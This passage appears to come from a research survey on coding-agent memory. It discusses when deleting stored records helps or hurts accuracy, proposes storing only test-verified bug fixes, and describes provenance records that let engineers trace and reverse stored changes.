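How well deletion works depends on how accurately records are judged. On the network task, a model judged records poorly and removed useful ones, which lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%. Deletion can also be the wrong repair for an outdated instruction. When Mehtiyev and colleagues removed pyflow's old test command, Sonnet 5.5 needed about as many tool calls as before, because it had to work out how to run the tests. Correcting the command saved about two calls per run.

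Storing only fixes that pass a test that reproduces the bug is a sensible rule, but no known study has tested it on a collection of bug fixes. MemDev-Bench would suit such a study because its 4,869 earlier tasks all have tests. Researchers could compare a memory of every attempted fix with one containing only those that passed. The tests would also need checking, as the pyflow runs show. Stored checks can mislead too. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) describes coding agents that relied on superficial checks from memory and missed what the new task required.

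A provenance record shows where a stored fix came from and which earlier records the model had read when it wrote the fix. Li and colleagues keep playbooks in the project's version history, so engineers can see and reverse each change. Wang and colleagues recorded which rules an agent had seen during each task, but only for their analysis. No known experiment has measured whether such records reduce repeated errors. However, a team that finds a wrong diagnosis could use them to look up the later transcripts and rules it may have influenced, instead of deleting only that entry.
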